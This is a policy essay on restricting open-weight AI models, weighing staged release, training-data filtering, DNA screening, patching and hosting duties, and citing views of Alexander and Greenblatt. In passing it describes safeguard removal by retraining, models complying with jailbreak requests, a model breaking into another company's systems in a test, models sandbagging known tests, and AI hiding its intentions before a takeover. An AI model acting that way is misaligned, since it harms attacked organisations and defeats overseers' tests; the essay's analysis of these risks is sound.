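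The best test of the idea so far is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners could use it during that time. On Z.ai's own figures, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, and trailed only those two at exploiting them. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, which later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for delaying an open release.

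Two weeks is a very short head start. With the starting values in Commey's model of delay, defenders would have about a 9% chance of finishing in time, compared with 70% if they had a year. Z.ai said its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, but the volunteers who maintain such projects still have to repair the flaws, and everyone who uses the software has to install the repairs. Z.ai then published the weights as planned and acknowledged that it could not control what people did with them.

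The limited release of Claude Mythos gave extra time only to some defenders, the handpicked technology and security companies that Axios (2026) described. Small firms and hospitals outside the group had to wait for others to protect them. Staged release mostly helps against attacks that defenders can prepare for within months. Amodei doubts that biological attacks are of this kind, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

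### Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent models from acquiring it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). For some of the models, they first removed text about dangerous biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen". The strictest filter dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the main training text. A milder filter used a small AI classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase of training, which cut the share removed in that phase from about 9% to 5%.

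The researchers then acted as attackers and tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining on 300 million tokens, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

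These results have important limits. The attackers retrained the models on 300 million tokens, only about 0.05% as much text as the original training used, and a well-funded group could do far more. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and none of the defences withstood an attack that combined this with retraining. The models were small by current standards. The researchers measured their knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology, and the answers are weak evidence of what a person could do in a laboratory.

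Evidence from other models is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked poorly in OpenAI's gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI did it. Filtering seems to work better for removing knowledge of a whole field of science than for removing general tendencies such as rudeness, and nobody knows whether larger models need more filtering. Fortune (2025) reported that such experiments are rare in public research because few universities or charities can afford to train models from scratch.

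Filtering mostly burdens biologists who want to run a model on their own computers, because it removes useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. A newer method might reduce that burden. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models that store dangerous knowledge in separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off. A developer could in principle publish the model without the biology module and offer the full version to vetted laboratories through its own service. Anthropic, some of whose staff took part, says the method resisted retraining on a small amount of malicious data about as well as filtering did. But the largest model had only 5 billion parameters, and AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) calls the research preliminary.

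Removing hacking skills is harder, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it. Z.ai, the developer of *GLM-5.3*, wrote in its notes on the model that its hacking ability grew faster than expected as training for coding and other tasks increased. That suggests a developer can't make a model excellent at programming without also making it fairly good at hacking. But Axios reports that Z.ai also trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities. A developer could leave out that step, though nobody outside the company knows how much of the hacking ability would remain.

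Other researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove after training, but with poor results. Tse and colleagues describe "unlearning" methods that were supposed to erase knowledge but only hid it, so that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples brought it back. Casper and colleagues think that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make this expensive. Even then, one expert could remove the safeguards and share the resulting model with everyone else.

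Ordinary refusals still offer some protection against impulsive people. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used common tricks to get around refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. All developers could meet a higher standard, and lawful users would lose little if the refusals were accurate.

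### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA. A supplier can screen each order against sequences from dangerous organisms and ask the customer to explain any order that matches. Most researchers would notice nothing, and those who study dangerous germs can usually prove where they work. Unlike a ban on new releases, screening works whether the buyer used an open model, a closed one or a textbook, and it covers models that developers have already published.

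Screening DNA orders can miss dangerous ones. In an exercise published in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening programs missed many of them. After an update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A laboratory with its own DNA-making machine may not need a supplier.

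Screening deserves stronger legal rules than it has had. In 2024 the US government told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen, but this did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in early 2026 would require suppliers to screen regardless of who is buying. Britain's guidance of October 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed compulsory screening as part of a biotechnology law, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve.

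A general duty to screen DNA orders would probably be the cheapest protection against biological attacks. But it works only on people who have to order DNA, so it would do less against a trained scientist with access to germs or equipment, such as the microbiology graduate in Zhang's example.

### Faster patching

Fixing a software flaw protects people from every attacker who relies on it, with or without AI. In May 2017 the malicious program WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Many organisations had not installed the patch, and restricting an AI model would not have helped them.

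Patching has become more urgent because capable models find flaws faster than people can fix them, and because publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to supply security updates, usually for at least five years. The burden falls mostly on manufacturers, and on hospitals and small firms that must interrupt work to install the updates. Some of the equipment in these hospitals and firms is too old to update, and paying to replace it may prevent more harm than any rule on AI models.

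### Duties on hosts, product builders and users

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source software project Drupal, wants the law to give each party a duty that matches what it controls. His *Responsibility follows control* (2026) compares AI with cars. Governments set safety standards for manufacturers, license drivers and punish bars that serve drunk customers, so no single party bears all the responsibility.

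Under his proposal, the developer of an open model would be responsible for testing it and for the decision to publish it. A site that hosts the weights would check where files come from and whether someone has tampered with them. A company that builds a product on the model would limit the data and tools the model can access, keep records, and require a person to approve risky actions. Users would be responsible for deliberate misuse.

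These duties mostly prevent accidents, since a criminal will not build approval steps into his own software. Duties on hosts are the exception, because hosts can remove models that someone has adapted for abuse. Removal would make such models harder for opportunistic attackers to find, but Tse and colleagues note that conditions on the original model often disappear when people upload altered versions. Licence terms are weaker still. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military had used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it.

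Hosting duties seem most useful against sexual deepfakes. Most people who make these images depend on software and models that others have prepared, and removing such tools burdens hardly anyone with a legitimate purpose. But image generators that already run on home computers would remain.

### When could a government still block a release?

Buytaert would let a government block publication only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce that danger instead of just moving access to another country or website. By catastrophic harm he means mass casualties or something comparably serious, not ordinary fraud and abuse. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he expected that one eventually would.

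Both conditions are good filters, because a ban that fails either one is nearly useless. The first is about marginal risk, and a model only slightly better than existing open models fails it. The second is about e, the share of attacks that a restriction prevents. A model probably fails this condition if an equally capable one will be released abroad next month.

Passing both is not enough to justify a ban. "Much easier" is a relative standard, and a release that raised the yearly chance of a disaster from one in a billion to one in 10 million would make it a hundred times more likely but still very unlikely. Buytaert's test also leaves out what lawful users would lose, which the fourth step of the proportionality test must count. His demand for clear evidence is his most disputable requirement, because the clearest evidence might be an attack.

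### What governments have chosen

Governments have mostly preferred to monitor open models or apply general safety rules to them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made the case for monitoring in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After a public consultation that drew 332 comments, it concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, measure how far open models trail closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew. It also admitted that evidence for a restriction might arrive only after someone had developed or released a dangerous model. President Biden had commissioned the advice in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

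The Trump administration later set up a voluntary safety review for AI models. Little about it is public, but in August 2026 MacCarthy reported that it apparently excluded open models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a new group, the Little Tech Association. He objects that publishing a model's weights does not make it less risky. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a badly configured test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. The exclusion is hard to defend, since a developer can correct a closed model after release but not an open one.

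The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. It selects systems by the computing power used to train them, so it would presumably cover both open and closed models. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours competition, instead suggests giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In return, they would have to publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after each had passed independent tests.

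The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Amodei and MacCarthy want. It excuses developers of free and open models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, try to break their safeguards, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they publish the weights. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. As Tse and colleagues point out, someone who alters a model enough to significantly change its abilities or risks takes on a developer's duties. But the Act was written mainly for companies that continue to run their models themselves, and a developer who has published the weights can learn about later incidents only if other people report them.

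Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance encouraging open source with keeping AI secure and controllable. Xi Jinping called for both in a July speech. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently considered the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases win foreign users for Chinese technology, and Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead the government to end them, because it already watches online life closely. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a likelier reason. The export controls that China had proposed by October suggest that the balance may be shifting. According to Tse and colleagues, a national standards committee has also advised developers and open-source communities to warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses.

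### Which dangers would remain?

Each measure leaves some attackers untouched.

| Measure | Who bears most of the burden | Attackers it could stop | Who could still get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory testing, with a ban on models that fail | Developers of the most capable models | People who need one of those models | Users of models from countries without tests |
| Staged release | Users who have to wait | Those whose methods defenders can block in time | Anyone whose target is slow to prepare |
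| Filtered training data | Biologists who want an open model | People who lack the knowledge | People who can supply it or retrain the model |
| DNA screening | Suppliers, and researchers who study dangerous germs | People who must order DNA | Those with their own equipment or a careless supplier |
| Faster patching | Software makers and their customers | Hackers who use known flaws | Hackers who find new flaws first |
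| Duties on hosts | Hosting sites | Opportunistic attackers | People who share copies privately |

If three measures each stop half of all attacks and their failures are unrelated, only one attack in eight gets through. If all three miss the same skilled people, half of all attacks still get through. The real share is probably in between, since someone able to retrain a model is also more likely to have access to a laboratory.

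A ban would also leave some of the remaining dangers in place, such as those from models already downloaded or released abroad. Those dangers are reasons for vaccines, patches and international agreements. A ban is justified only if it would reduce a danger that the other measures miss.

The most plausible case for a ban is a new open model that could guide a trained person or a small team through making a germ that could cause an epidemic. The case assumes that the developer trained the model on unfiltered text and that nobody else is about to publish a similar one. DNA screening might not stop such a team, and a vaccine would come too late. A ban might also be justified for a model that could attack many essential services at once, faster than anyone could repair them. It would not be justified for a model that mostly helps criminals break into badly protected firms, because patching addresses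 that harm with less burden on everyone else.

The break-even test is harder for a ban to pass once the narrower measures are in place. In the earlier illustration, open models added 140 dollars a year to each person's expected loss if easy access created many new attackers. If the narrower measures removed seven eighths of that, 17.50 dollars would remain. Most of the remaining attackers would be skilled, and a ban might stop only a tenth of them, preventing 1.75 dollars of loss per person. That is less than the 4 dollars a ban on all open models cost in the example, but more than the 40 cents a limit on the few most capable models cost. If open models added only 1.40 dollars to the expected loss, the lower estimate, the benefit would be about 2 cents and neither rule would pass.

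## Should limits come before or after a first serious attack?

The estimates of what open models add to the danger of biological attacks ran from $1.40 to $140 per person a year. A government that cannot tell which is closer to the truth may want to wait for better evidence. While it waits, it can hold a model back until tests show what the model can do, or it can let developers publish until an attack shows that the danger is real. A mistaken delay loses months that nobody can get back, but the government can end it at any time. It cannot recall published weights, so a mistaken release is harder to correct.

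### The value of waiting for information

Economists have worked out how much this difference should count. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop natural land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road if they learn that the forest matters little, but those who build first cannot restore the forest if they learn that it mattered a great deal. Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

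An invented example shows why. Publishing a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for two years, but there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous and that publishing it would cause harm of 200. Publishing now brings 20 in benefits and an expected harm of 20, so it is worth 0. The developer could instead spend the first year on tests that would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. There is a 90% chance that the tests clear the model and the developer gains 10 in the second year. Otherwise the developer never publishes and loses nothing, so waiting is worth 9.

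If the harm would be only 100, publishing now is worth 10 and waiting is still worth 9, so the developer should publish. The two choices are equally good when the harm is 110.

| Harm if the model is dangerous | Publish now | Wait a year, and tests reveal the danger | Wait a year and learn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

The difference between the last two columns is what economists call quasi-option value, the extra value that waiting has because the decision-maker will learn something. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that a positive value does not mean waiting is best. In the second row it is 9, yet publishing now is still better by 1. Arrow and Fisher had also said that an irreversible action can be right, but argued that people who ignore the chance to learn will underestimate the case for delay.

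The example assumes perfect tests. If tests missed a fifth of dangerous models, waiting would be worth 5.2 when the harm is 200. If they missed half, even a model that passed would be too risky to publish, so waiting would be worth nothing.

Waiting also provides no information about the danger if only release can reveal it. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill to find out how much there is. The chance to learn is then a reason to go ahead with some development, though perhaps only a few exploratory wells. They thought environmental harms were usually different, because scientists could study a forest without felling it.

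AI models fall between these two cases. Tests before release can narrow the estimate of p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but they give almost no information about m, the share of people who would try. A developer can learn a little about m by first offering the model through a monitored service and counting the people who ask for help with weapons, which serves roughly the same purpose as an exploratory well.

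Holding models back can also reduce what everyone else learns. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, warns that if companies use their best models internally while the public sees only weaker ones, society may get less warning and less time to adapt. A delay is therefore most useful if outsiders can examine the model in the meantime.

### Alexander's argument for waiting until something happens

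In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues against campaigning for an early ban. He is neutral about open weights and doubts that governments will tolerate them for long. He thinks the public hates preparing for disasters but readily reacts, or overreacts, after they happen, and he cites the attacks of September 2001, COVID and the Hugging Face incident as examples. He concludes that people should put political effort into early action only when acting after the first, smaller disaster would be too late.

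Alexander thinks AI systems turning against people would meet that condition, because a clever adversary would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking would not, because governments would act long before the internet collapsed, even if hacks with open models might cost billions of dollars. He makes a similar argument about biological attacks. AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, so that someone who mails anthrax kills two people instead of one. He expects governments would then panic and ban everything.

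He also thinks that an early campaign would fail, because supporters of open weights are numerous and determined. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was urging American lawmakers to preserve access to open models as recently as 2 December (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). A LessWrong post from November likewise advises people who fear extremely powerful AI to focus on stopping development at the leading companies, which does not require a ban on open models (danielms, 2026, *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*). Its author works for a company that serves open models.

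Events since August give some support to the part of the argument about hacking. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, although other things may have contributed. In October, China proposed to ban the export of AI tools that can attack government networks or critical infrastructure. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that several Chinese developers then weakened the hacking abilities of their new models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship without the weights. So harm grew, and a government responded before anything like a catastrophe. But fear of attacks may not have been the main reason. An analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these abilities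 as strategic assets. The United States has not responded with a ban, but the summer's best-known intrusion involved closed models, so it was a poor test of how Americans would respond to an attack with an open one.

Alexander concedes that there might not be an early biological attack to serve as a warning. Such attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the point where models double an attacker's effectiveness and the point where they multiply it by a thousand. The historical record contains two deadly attacks in about four decades, or one every 20 years. If AI doubled that rate and two years passed between those two points, the chance of no deadly attack in between would be 82%.

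His reply is that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would alarm governments enough to act. If attempts also became ten times as common, there would be about one deadly attack a year, and the chance of two years without one would fall to 14%. That is a large improvement, but it depends on a guess about m. Investigators would also have to discover that AI had helped the attacker, which is hard if he ran an open model on his own computer and no company kept a record. A government frightened by hacking might also restrict only hacking tools.

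### Greenblatt's estimate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use weapons of mass destruction. Soon afterwards, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered models that really could give this help with biological weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he estimated that publishing the weights of such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed with good safeguards.

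Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a pandemic. Greenblatt put the deaths from COVID at around 30 million and thought open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1%. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean an average of 30,000 deaths a year, so the estimate also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the chance of something worse than COVID. He called the estimate very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent people would try. Heavy media coverage of a first attack might inspire others, as he thinks has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

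If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or $12.50 to $125 per person worldwide. To offset this, publishing the weights instead of keeping the same model closed would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1%, and Greenblatt doubted that it would. On these figures alone, he thought publication did more harm than good.

He nevertheless thought open releases were probably justified, because he was more worried about AI systems escaping human control, which he considered about 30% likely. Researchers outside the companies can study and alter open models, and a public that sees what AI can do may take the danger more seriously. Even a slight reduction in the chance of a takeover could save more lives than biological attacks would take. But he described the deaths from such attacks as a "large tax in blood" for an uncertain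 benefit, and he would not campaign for open releases. He advised people who shared his main worry not to spend political effort opposing them, and to press companies to test their models honestly and keep their safety promises.

Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely should draw the opposite conclusion from the same estimates. Greenblatt himself says the trade would probably not make sense if he expected governments and companies to handle future risks well. One reader also questioned the benefit, writing that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, a limit on only the most capable models would preserve most of the research that Greenblatt values. Greenblatt replied that researchers would probably use somewhat larger models over time, and agreed that the size of the benefit was quite uncertain.

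His estimate also applies only to models that have reached this level. He gave OpenAI's o3 perhaps a 35% chance of offering substantial help, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues later found that models of that period gave beginners at most a modest benefit. Newer models may have passed the threshold. Greenblatt himself expected open releases to become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or help design new biological weapons.

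### If the first attack is the catastrophe

Alexander and Greenblatt both advise against a campaign, but they picture the danger differently. Alexander's example is anthrax, which does not normally spread from person to person, so an attacker who is slightly better at using it kills slightly more people. A contagious virus may die out after a few cases or infect millions. When attackers get slightly better at making one, the first result may be a slightly higher chance of a pandemic, with no small attack beforehand as a warning. If open models added 0.3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, there would still be a 97% chance that they caused none in ten years. A government that waited for proof would probably see nothing wrong for a decade, and might then lose millions of people in a single pandemic.

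A ban imposed after the first attack also does less than one imposed before it, because attackers keep every model already published and the ban can deny them only later improvements. Similarly, a free program that directs AI models through a break-in remained available after its developer withdrew it in October because criminals and state-linked groups were using it. Copies still circulate, including a commercial edition, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. One of those groups had used it against more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight, though researchers confirmed break-ins at only nine. China's proposed controls have the same limit, because they are expected to leave existing open-source licences in force, as the Russian site iXBT reports in *Китай предлагает ввести экспортные ограничения на ИИ-модели* (2026).

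Open models trail closed ones by some months, so a government could act on dangers found in tests of closed models instead of waiting for an attack. It would have to write and pass a rule within those months, and few legislatures work that fast unless they have prepared the rule beforehand.

### Precaution on both sides

The usual argument for acting before there is proof is the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement, contains the mild version. It says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because they lack full scientific certainty. In 1998 a group of environmentalists went further and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a potentially harmful activity.

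Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, largely accepts the mild version of the principle but argues that the strong one "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including a ban or doing nothing, creates some risk, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids them all. If developers must prove that publishing a model is safe, a government should have to prove that a ban is safe too. That would be hard, because Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in, and a ban might leave the next victim without one.

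Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They react more strongly to losses than to gains they never receive, so harm from a new technology stands out more than a cure that nobody discovers. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind, which is why air travel frightens people more than heat waves. Some who invoke the principle have their own interests to protect. Sunstein mentions European farmers who used it against American competitors. Companies that sell closed models could use it against open ones.

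In later work, Sunstein defended a narrower principle for irreversible harm, under which society pays a premium to keep its options open while it gathers information (*Irreparability as Irreversibility*, 2018). This is close to Arrow and Fisher's reasoning, and it suits the publication of weights better than the strong version does. It does not automatically favour restriction, though, because a policy's costs can also be irreversible. The OECD's example is money spent on equipment that has only one use. Similarly, a start-up that closes during a two-year ban on open models will not reopen when the ban ends, and its engineers may have moved to companies that sell closed ones.

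Restrictions can also outlast their reasons, as the shoe rule at American airports did. Rules adopted in alarm may be badly designed from the start. Mill blamed the clause against women buying arsenic on two or three recent poisonings. This is a problem for Alexander's plan. He expects governments to panic after the first disaster and ban everything, and a law written in a panic could easily cover the student's small model along with the dangerous one. This is also a reason to write the rule before the attack, even if it takes effect later.

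### Thresholds, expiry dates and reviews

A law can set a threshold in advance and restrict nothing until a model crosses it. This lets officials draft the rules calmly and lets developers know what to expect. It also avoids a fight over models that are still fairly harmless. Greenblatt thinks restricting those models early to set a precedent, as some people favour, would take a lot of effort for a doubtful gain.

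*How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists thresholds of this kind in China's draft rules, including at least 10^26 computing operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, and a place among the world's top ten models on relevant rankings. Officials can easily check size and computing power, but neither measures danger well, and a smaller model may later do what only a giant one can do now. The ranking is a worse measure because there will always be ten models in the top ten, however many of them are dangerous.

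A threshold based on tested ability would match the danger more closely. For example, a law could delay the release of any open model that completes "The Last Ones", a British simulated attack, in at least half of its attempts. Kimi K3, which completed it in one attempt in ten, could have been released without delay, while an open model as good as the two most reliable closed ones would have had to wait. Developers might train a model to do badly on a known test, so the tests would need to change and an outside body would need to run them.

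The threshold could also be the gap between open and closed models. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, suggests that open models should ideally trail closed ones by a year or two, so that the world can prepare. If open models seemed likely to catch up, the post proposes requiring a period of "responsible disclosure", in which defenders could use a model before its weights were released. Security researchers similarly tell software makers about flaws before publishing them. In hacking ability, the present gap is well short of a year or two.

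An expiry date deals with the opposite worry, that a limit will never end. In the two-year example, the first year of waiting was worthwhile because the tests would settle the question. A second year would mean giving up another 10 in benefits, and it would make sense only if the developer expected to learn something more. This suggests that a government that wants to extend a delay should have to say what it still expects to find out, and by when.

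China has adopted an interim measure that works partly in this way. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the technologies on the draft list before making them. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that this duty lasts only until the final list takes effect and gives officials data for deciding what to license. The burden is light, but the measure has no fixed end date, so a slow ministry could keep it going for years. The EU's temporary rules on scanning messages do have an end date, and legislators have already replaced them once after they expired. An expiry date therefore forces a debate but doesn't guarantee that the rule will end.

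Compulsory reviews make that debate better informed. Reviewers could publish how many models the rule has delayed, what the tests have found, what lawful users have lost, and whether attackers have switched to foreign models. They should not work for the agency that administers the rule, since its officials have little reason to end it.

Automatic expiry is riskier for a ban on publishing weights than for most rules. If an airport rule lapses because legislators run out of time, they can restore it the following week, but once a ban on a dangerous model lapses, its developer can publish the weights that day, and no later vote can recall them. It would be safer to let waiting periods and registration duties expire automatically but keep a ban on a particular model in force until an independent body reviews it. That body should have a fixed deadline, and the developer should be able to go to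 court if the body misses it.
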